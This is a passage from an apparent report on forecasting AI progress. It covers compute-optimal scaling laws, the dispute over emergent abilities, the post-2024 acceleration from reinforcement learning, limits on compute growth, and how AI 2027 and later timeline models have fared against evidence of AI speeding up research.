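Developers use scaling laws to decide how to allocate training compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens. The same amount of compute can therefore train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more.

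Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute (*C*) should go into model size (*N*), with *N* growing as C<sup>0.73</sup> and training data (*D*) as C<sup>0.27</sup>. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the same drivers but found that both *N* and *D* should grow as C<sup>0.5</sup>. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the first rule gives a model 155 times larger with 6 times the data, and the second gives 32 times as much of each.

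By 2022 several developers had trained very large models on about 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
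| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

Chinchilla beat all three larger models on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher. With the constants that Pearce and Song quote, a developer who divided compute well between model size and training data could have matched Gopher's error with about half the compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the older study's error came from its learning-rate schedule, which sets how much each batch of text changes the model as training proceeds. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced the older result and then corrected the method one step at a time.

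| Method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Matching the decay of the learning rate to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and related settings for each model size | 0.50 |

Learning rate decay, the original suspected cause, made little difference, and the last row doesn't use it. The other corrections matter mostly for small models. Leaving out the last layer understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Warmup, when the learning rate rises gradually at the start of training, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size. Small models needed extra text to get through it, which made data needs seem to grow slowly with compute.

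Pearce and Song reached a similar answer mostly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up half of a model with about 20 million total parameters. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The older study identified the right drivers, and its formula fitted its data closely. It went wrong because it relied on small models, which take little compute to test, and several small distortions in those results changed the slope it predicted for larger models.

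The newer law has weaknesses too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) re-estimated its constants from 240 of the original training runs, which raised the floor, the error that more compute can't remove, from 1.69 to 1.82. Both versions predict an error of about 1.9 to 2.0 for Chinchilla itself, but more compute could remove 0.23 of that under the original constants and only 0.16 under the new ones.

Forecasters also need data in which the causes vary separately. If every model in the sample has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, forecasters can't tell how much each contributes. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the formulas to such samples and then tested them on models with other ratios. The Chinchilla formula explained 78% of the variation in the new models' error, and Kaplan's explained 50%.

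A close fit is weak evidence that a scaling law will hold far outside the range it was tested on. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines two older ones. In one of the paper's comparisons, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation and the new formula explained 99.8%. The new formula's errors were about half as large within the tested range, but the two formulas were almost equally inaccurate far outside it.

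### From error to ability

Even a perfect forecast of a model's error is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. The error is an average over all kinds of text, while a benchmark tests particular skills and usually marks each answer right or wrong.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined where predictability is lost by measuring how closely results on individual questions followed training compute, across five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the probability that the model gave to the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they compared that probability with those of the other answer choices, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring the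 answers as right or wrong weakened the relation further.

A larger model can predict the right answer better and still get a question wrong, because its choice also depends on how much probability it gives the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, so it picks the right one. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%, so it picks the wrong one. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probability of each wrong answer as well.

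The relation between a model's error and its score can be much tighter when scores are averaged over a whole benchmark. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mix of text and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same error did equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores rose steadily as the error fell. On the other four, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, the models did no better than guessing until the error fell to about 2.2, and improved as it fell further.

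A forecaster could use that threshold only for models trained on similar text, and only after some model has crossed it. Even then, the compute needed to reach it depends on the exponent α. With an error floor of 1.8, reducing the error from 2.4 to 2.2 takes about 10 times the compute if α is 0.178 and about 58 times if α is 0.1.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They list more than 20 examples. In one, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and then accuracy jumped.

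In one of their examples, the model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design might be to blame. That explanation was reasonable, but Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later succeeded with about eight times more compute (about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP).

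Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps come mostly from how answers are scored. As in the earlier ten-step problem, one wrong step makes the whole answer count as wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get 12% of 20-step answers right. At 98% per step, it will get 67% right.

They supported this with several tests. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic answers, scores rose steadily with model size instead of jumping. When they used many more test questions, even the small models scored slightly better than chance, though a short test would have recorded their accuracy as zero. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

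Their argument explains why a score can stay near zero for a long time while a model improves, but it doesn't fully explain how fast the score then rises. Suppose the rate of slips falls in proportion to C<sup>−0.2</sup>, slightly faster than the error falls in the Chinchilla law. Cutting slips from 10% to 2% then takes about 3,000 times the compute, and a tenfold increase only raises the score from 12% to 27%. For a score to jump from near zero to high within a tenfold increase, the model's accuracy on each step must therefore improve much faster than its general prediction of text.

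The scoring rule doesn't fully explain the jumps in performance. Wei and colleagues had already considered it and called it "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because some jumps appear on multiple-choice tasks. Du and colleagues scored MMLU by the probability of the right answer, which gives partial credit, and still found the threshold.

Chance may account for some of these jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes, some models learned to add longer numbers than they had seen and others failed completely. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. Scaling studies usually train one model at each size, so a single lucky run can look like a threshold. On this evidence, a forecaster should predict the probability that a model of a given size learns a skill. However, the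 experiments used toy models and partly retrained small ones, and nobody can afford hundreds of runs at the largest scale.

People who use a model usually need the whole answer to be right, so partial credit doesn't make the rise to 67% any smaller for them. Partial credit helps the forecaster, who can measure success on each step before the model gets any complete answers right. This works only if mistakes are independent and the model doesn't correct them. If a model makes mistakes on 10% of its steps but starts catching and fixing four-fifths of them, it ends up with 98% of steps correct, and its score rises from 12% to 67% although it makes as many mistakes as before.

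### The change of 2024

From 2024, developers found ways to train models to do this kind of checking. They began spending much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. They also let models reason at length before answering, which uses compute each time someone asks a question. The 2020 and 2022 formulas include neither input.

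Wei and colleagues had reported that asking a model to write out its steps helped on mathematics problems only above about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training compute, which hinted that reasoning would matter more for larger models. Tests on small models alone would have shown no benefit. This is an interaction, because the value of longer reasoning depends on how capable the model already is.

OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. In December it announced o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25% in OpenAI's own test. The S-shape of benchmark scores doesn't explain that jump, which is 2.8 in log-odds, as large as a rise from 25% to 84%.

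METR's time horizons also began to double faster. The table combines figures from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) and *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), two essays by a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
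| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, measured partway through the year | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| 2025, measured in early 2026 | about 3.5 months | about 11-fold |

Part of the difference between the last two rows comes from models released late in 2025. In the first essay, the writer thought the faster pace might be a single bump caused by o3, after which the old rate would return, and expected a doubling time of about 170 days. Later models didn't fit that forecast.

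Epoch AI found a similar change in its capabilities index. With a single bend in the trend, the best fit is in April 2024, when growth sped up by 90%, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Using the same method, it found a 40% acceleration in time horizons in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the claim more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, using only early data each time, and checked which curve best predicted the next six months. For three of the measures (the index, time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks), two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, gave the best forecasts. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well,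 so the study couldn't settle the exact rate.

### What researchers can predict about reinforcement learning

Researchers have started to fit scaling laws to the new inputs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve for the share of problems that a model solves:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

*C* is now the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C<sub>mid</sub> is the amount that takes the score halfway to its ceiling, and *B* sets how steeply the score rises. When the training method was chosen to behave predictably, the early part of a run closely predicted its final score. According to the study, a method that looks better with little compute can also be worse with a lot. Small-scale tests had misled developers about model size in the same way.

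*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a simpler law in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. Their forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute in the fitted data, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

To see why the limit is so short, suppose a model's score starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 80%, *B* is 1, and training has reached the midpoint, where the score is 50%. The simpler law can match both the score and its slope at that point.

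| Further compute | S-shaped law | Constant gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 60% | 60% |
| 10-fold | 75% | 85% |
| 100-fold | 79% | 119% |

The choice of scaling law hardly affects a forecast for up to a doubling of compute. Beyond that, the forecast depends on the performance ceiling, which appears in the data only late in a training run. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, most runs stop long before then. If a developer's compute for reinforcement learning grows fourfold a year, it doubles in six months, so any forecast further ahead than that depends on the ceiling.

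Other scaling laws may help developers more than forecasters. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in training compute. With these laws, developers can make good use of their compute, but the laws don't predict which new tasks the resulting model will be able to do.

The best choice also depends on the developer's aim. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Chinchilla's 2022 rule of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises error for a given training budget, without accounting for the cost of running the model. Developers who expect heavy use now train smaller models on far more text, because small models are cheaper to run. Running costs matter even more for models that reason at length. A forecaster who used the rule to work out a model's size from its training compute would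 therefore often guess too high.

### A new driver, or an old trend on a better measure?

A new driver of progress may have caused the change in 2024. Scaling laws for error still held, but the input they described was no longer the only thing that determined the pace. The British model of money demand failed in the same way when banks began to pay interest on current accounts.

Another explanation is that ability had been improving at a steady pace and newer measures only make it look faster. The forum post *General capability* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, since the size of a one-point step on either scale depends on the assumptions of the statistical model behind it. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from the scale. The dates give this explanation some support, since the bend in the index comes five months before the first reasoning model. However, a method that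 allows only one bend may date a gradual change badly.

The evidence favours a new driver, at least for mathematics and programming. Time horizons use human hours as their unit, so they don't depend on the index's scale, and they sped up too. Epoch AI also built an index from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, using much the same statistical method, and found no acceleration there. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't aimed reinforcement learning at that kind of task. If the method had created the acceleration, it should have appeared there as well. (There is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a modest change could have escaped notice.)

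Epoch AI finds that the best non-reasoning models, which lack the new inputs, kept gaining about 6 points a year until early 2025, while the best reasoning models have gained 14 a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, so at the slower rate the best model would have scored about 142 in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month. The 20-point difference is larger than the 13 points that separate a model scoring 20% on ARC-AGI from one scoring 80%.

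The gains are also largest where reinforcement learning should help most. A computer can easily check a proof or run a program, so developers can reward correct results, and the model can test its own work and try again. In early 2026 a Redwood Research essay estimated that time horizons were about 20 times longer on large, easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks. The writer had expected them to be about four times longer. The essay also described judgement in less clear-cut work as improving much more slowly.

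Nobody has separated the effects of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and other changes that arrived in the same months, so "a new driver" may be several. It is also uncertain how long the faster pace will last. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, argues that developers may be getting a temporary boost by scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 10% of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows fourfold. After about two and a half years it would use all the compute, and could then grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI's index showed no such slowdown up to June 2026, but on those numbers none would be expected by then if the build-up began in late 2024.

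## Can growth in compute and AI research be extrapolated?

In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Growth then slowed to roughly 3.6- to 4.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's measurements. Extending the 2018 trend to 2026 gives about 300-million-fold growth over eight years, while fourfold growth a year gives about 65,000-fold. The extrapolation is too high by a factor of almost 5,000, although OpenAI's estimate may well have been right for the years it examined.

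### Money, chips, power and time

Training compute is a product of three things:

training compute = money spent on chips × computing speed per dollar × length of the run

Suppose that each year a company spends twice as much on chips, a dollar buys 1.4 times the speed, and training runs last 1.4 times as long. Training compute then grows 3.9-fold a year, close to the measured rate. (These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.)

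The length of the training run reaches its limit first. A three-month run that gets 1.4 times longer every year lasts almost a year after four years. Training for much longer than that makes little sense, because methods become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that takes a year to train is built with methods a third as efficient as the newest ones. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in this example falls from 3.9-fold to 2.8-fold a year.

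Spending can grow for longer, but not at this pace. If the chips for one training run cost $10 billion and the bill doubles every year, it passes $300 billion in five years. That is about 1% of US output, the share at which Cotra expected spending to level off. Electricity also limits growth. If a computing cluster gets 2.8 times faster each year and its chips become 1.4 times more energy-efficient, it needs twice as much power every year. A cluster that draws 0.1 gigawatts today would draw about 100 in ten years, roughly a fifth of average US electricity use. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so most of the supply for the next two years already exists or is under construction. This makes compute easier to forecast two years ahead than ten.

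Cheaper chips are the steadiest of the three, since the price of computing has fallen for decades. But at 1.4-fold a year, a thousandfold gain takes 20 years, compared with five at 3.9-fold. A forecaster who extends today's growth in training compute into the 2030s is therefore mostly assuming that spending will keep growing.

The size of the largest training run may also have become a poor guide to how a company uses its chips. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that no leading company had completed a much larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. They were very unsure, because companies keep these figures secret. Other measures of compute had grown roughly as they predicted, and AI systems had kept improving. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the switch to reinforcement learning in 2024–25 produced roughly two years' worth of ordinary progress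 without faster growth in compute costs. It still forecast slower progress in 2026–27, but progress at Anthropic, at least, seems to have sped up in 2026, possibly because of AI itself.

### The feedback from AI to AI research

If AI systems help researchers build better AI systems, progress leads to more progress, as infections lead to more infections in an epidemic. The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, has built the most detailed public model of this feedback loop.

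1. Researchers and AI agents write code and run experiments, which use compute.
2. The experiments lead to better methods. Each further improvement takes more work than the last, because people find the easy ones first.
3. Better methods and more training compute together raise effective compute.
4. Higher effective compute produces AI systems that can do a larger share of the coding and have better "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
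5. These systems speed up the work in the first step.

The model estimates when two milestones will be reached. An *Automated Coder* exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. Between the two, faster coding helps less and less, because the experiments it makes possible still need compute. Research taste becomes more important, because better taste gets more out of each experiment. Whether progress accelerates after that depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

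The group originally forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons. This requires deciding what horizon an Automated Coder would have, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite horizon is right. It also requires deciding whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. A user of the December 2025 version who removed the assumption that doublings get easier got 2042, while the group's own forecasts were around 2030.

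Since August 2026 the group has given most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one of these estimates at a time.

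| Change to the estimates | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 7 months | 30 | early 2029 |

The target matters least, as in the earlier calculations about dates. The doubling time and today's uplift matter much more, and the evidence on both is poor. A survey of Anthropic's staff produced an estimate of 4 for today's uplift, while Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on a study by METR. Two forecasters who agree on the entire model can therefore make forecasts more than two and a half years apart because they accept different estimates of today's uplift.

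### How AI 2027 fared

AI 2027 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might progress to superintelligence. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that actual progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and a month later the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them.

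The result depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Of the 15 graded in February, seven were about compute, and most of those were on pace. Counting all 15 equally gave a mean of 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category so that compute would not dominate. Most of their uncertainty concerned "what capability level a given amount of compute gets you". The forecast for compute, the driver, was about right, but the size of its effect was in doubt.

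The other results were mixed. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The speed-up of AI research was far below the prediction, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. The baseline was also wrong for the revenue question in the AI Digest survey.

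How well AI 2027 predicted the growth of AI time horizons depends on which version of its forecast is used. METR's 80% time horizons have grown at 66% of the pace shown in a widely shared graph of AI 2027's expected time horizons, but that graph contained an error. They have grown at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the AI 2027 group's model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027.

The blogger titotal had found the problem with the graph in 2025. No version of the model had produced the curve, and the caption listed each doubling as 15% easier, while the model used 10%. Eli Lifland, who built much of the model, compared the curve with simulations and agreed that it wasn't representative. Titotal also applied the model's formula for how much AI speeds up research to past years. It implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had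 estimated that AI tools added only 3% to 30%. The group had set the speed-up for the present and the future but hadn't checked the formula's results for the past.

Titotal's broader objection was that the data can't show which curve is right. Two of titotal's curves fit METR's results almost equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The objection still applies to any forecast that depends on doublings getting easier, and the group accepts that people can disagree strongly about it.

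### Dates that moved later, then earlier

After correcting its first model, the group replaced it in December 2025. The new model's forecast for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than the first's, mostly because the group assumed a smaller speed-up from partly automated research. Since then, the forecast dates have moved steadily earlier.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
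|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The change in the last row is larger than it looks, because the Superhuman AI Researcher is the harder milestone. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and he expected faster progress than anyone else in the group. Since August, the group's forecasts have also been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

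The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April revision. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one. In a simple extrapolation from a horizon of 1.5 hours, the faster doubling brings the date forward by 18 months and the lower requirement by about nine.

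In August the group was more confident, because extrapolations of time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates. But the same few people had chosen the inputs to all three, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. Within three months, new evidence suggested that AI had sped up Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

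In February, the group graded the speed-up of research as well behind AI 2027. Its November update puts the speed-up five months ahead. The group treats this change as a real acceleration that its model did not predict.

### Does AI speed up researchers?

The best-designed study of how AI tools affect developers' speed is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Experienced open-source developers could use AI tools on some tasks but not on others. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it was making them faster. METR stressed that the finding applied to early-2025 tools in one setting. In a related test on a few similar tasks, an AI agent's code often passed the automatic tests but rarely passed a manual review.

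The AI Futures Project reports that a later METR study found AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks these figures are too low, because developers who expect AI to help a lot are less willing to join a study in which they may have to work without it. Such trials therefore get harder to run as the tools improve, much as benchmarks become less informative when scores approach the maximum.

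The numbers are much higher inside the companies. Anthropic's staff reported a median coding uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and an average of 4 in April 2026. The comparison is rough because the earlier survey covered only some of the heaviest users, but if the figures are taken literally, the excess over 1 doubled every two months. Self-reports were wrong about the direction of the effect in METR's trial, and there is no strong reason to trust the size they give here. They could still reveal a trend if the exaggeration stays constant.

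Records of the code itself avoid that problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, researchers must be more than twice as productive overall. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

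The AI Futures Project changed its forecast because of evidence on how fast AI models were improving, rather than on how much AI was helping researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises its figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the earlier rate of 1 gives about 1.7, which the AI Futures Project's model had not predicted.

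These numbers are less certain than the interval suggests. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone would fit a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos and then the old rate of growth. The unreleased models make the data look like a faster trend. A jump and a faster trend look alike for a few months, but they lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

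The 80% figure is a judgement that outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and some people who follow the subject closely had expected much less. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

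### What a doubling of progress requires

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress implies speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If each contributes half and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Better methods in turn depend on both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these two inputs are equally important and multiply, tripling the pace through labour alone takes nine times as much labour.

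Cotra's own range for the uplift is four to nine, because it is uncertain how much of the acceleration AI caused. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. An uplift of ten would be as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the latest internal models. This agrees with the calculation, but it is a self-report.

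By the same arithmetic, a large gain in researchers' productivity can produce only a small gain in overall progress. In August, Greenblatt privately estimated that AI made researchers' labour about 1.7 times as productive. The square root of 1.7 is about 1.3, so methods would improve 1.3 times as fast and overall progress would be only 1.15 times as fast. That is the low end of what Greenblatt had expected, and it would be hard to detect in a year of benchmark scores.

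All of this depends on the inputs multiplying, which happens when ρ, which measures how easily one input replaces another, is near 0. The next table uses the earlier formula to show how much labour it takes to triple the pace of improvement in methods if AI does not increase experimental compute.

| ρ | Relation between labour and experimental compute | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | perfect substitutes | 5-fold |
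| 0.5 | good substitutes | 6-fold |
| near 0 | inputs multiply | 9-fold |
| −0.5 | weak substitutes | 42-fold |
| −1 | poor substitutes | impossible |

At ρ = −1, unlimited labour would at most double the pace. If METR's estimates are right and the formula is roughly realistic, labour and experimental compute can't be such poor substitutes. AI could also help in a way the formula leaves out, by choosing better experiments, so that researchers learn more from the same compute. The AI Futures Project's model relies heavily on this effect.

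### Two answers from the same laboratories

The direct evidence on ρ is contradictory. Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily compute and researchers replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model the two are substitutes, so a large supply of AI researchers could make up for limited compute. In their alternative model, which adjusts for the size of each year's leading AI systems, the two are complements, so a shortage of compute would hold research back however many researchers there were.

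The disagreement is over what counts as a unit of compute. If a laboratory has 100 times as much compute as it did some years ago, and the leading models also take 100 times as much compute to train, it can run 100 times as many experiments of a fixed size but no more full-scale experiments than before. The baseline model is the better description if small experiments teach researchers what they need to know about large models, and the alternative is better if only experiments near full scale do.

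Both are reasonable, and the history of scaling laws supports each of them in part. Kaplan and colleagues drew a wrong conclusion from small models, but Porian and colleagues corrected it using small models too, so careful researchers can learn a lot with little compute. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents did much research. The number of researchers never grew a hundredfold in a year during that period, so nobody has observed the situation being forecast.

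*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four possible constraints besides compute for experiments: human labour, the compute needed to run AI researchers, the compute to train new models, and data. Human labour can be a severe constraint even when AI does most of the work. If AI does 80% of a research project instantly and people do the other 20% at their old speed, the project goes at most five times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how quickly the human share might shrink, but deliberately leaves out limits on training and experimental compute.

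*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is relevant evidence because METR saw the internal data, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which ones METR examined or how closely.

### Fast and slow forecasts

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not accelerated significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if new ideas are getting harder to find and AI's large contribution only keeps progress at its old pace. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between them,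 or the interview may have been more promotional than the October report.

Forecasters who see the same evidence still disagree widely. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work. In a debate on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would become better than any human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040.

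Several methods support the faster forecast. Lifland and colleagues got dates between early 2027 and mid-2028 by extrapolating research taste, staff reports of uplift and the share of research tasks that AI performs at Anthropic, and by keeping only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate. But most of these methods depend on data from one company. The last method has another weakness. The observed speed-up was very unlikely under the model, so the remaining runs have unusual settings, and the group couldn't establish which part of the model was wrong.

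An earlier survey suggests that the two sides could move closer if AI outdid human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was before 2029, meaning two years in which effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. At tenfold growth a year, that would be a millionfold gain in two years. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Assuming AI did outdo human researchers on such projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Most of the disagreement disappeared, though the groups were small and some participants seem to have understood the question differently.

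Success on month-long projects would show that AI can do the work, but not whether compute then holds progress back, which is the more important disagreement now. A direct test would be to measure how fast a company's methods improve while its compute grows at the usual rate. In one version of its calculation, the AI Futures Project assumes that AI sped up Anthropic's progress 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November. The excess over 1 grew 3.5-fold in those six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. If it grew 3.5-fold again, progress would run at about 3.5 times its old pace by May 2027. But if labour and experimental compute are weak substitutes, with ρ at −0.5, the limit is 2.5 times the old pace, however good the AI researchers become. At ρ = −1, the limit is 1.5 times.

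A result above 3 in mid-2027 would therefore be strong evidence for the faster forecasts, and a result still near 2 would favour Erdil's. Testing this would require new benchmarks that the next models don't saturate, comparable figures from more than one company, and permission for the evaluators to publish those figures.

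## Which forecasting practices reduce these errors?

### Ranges instead of single numbers

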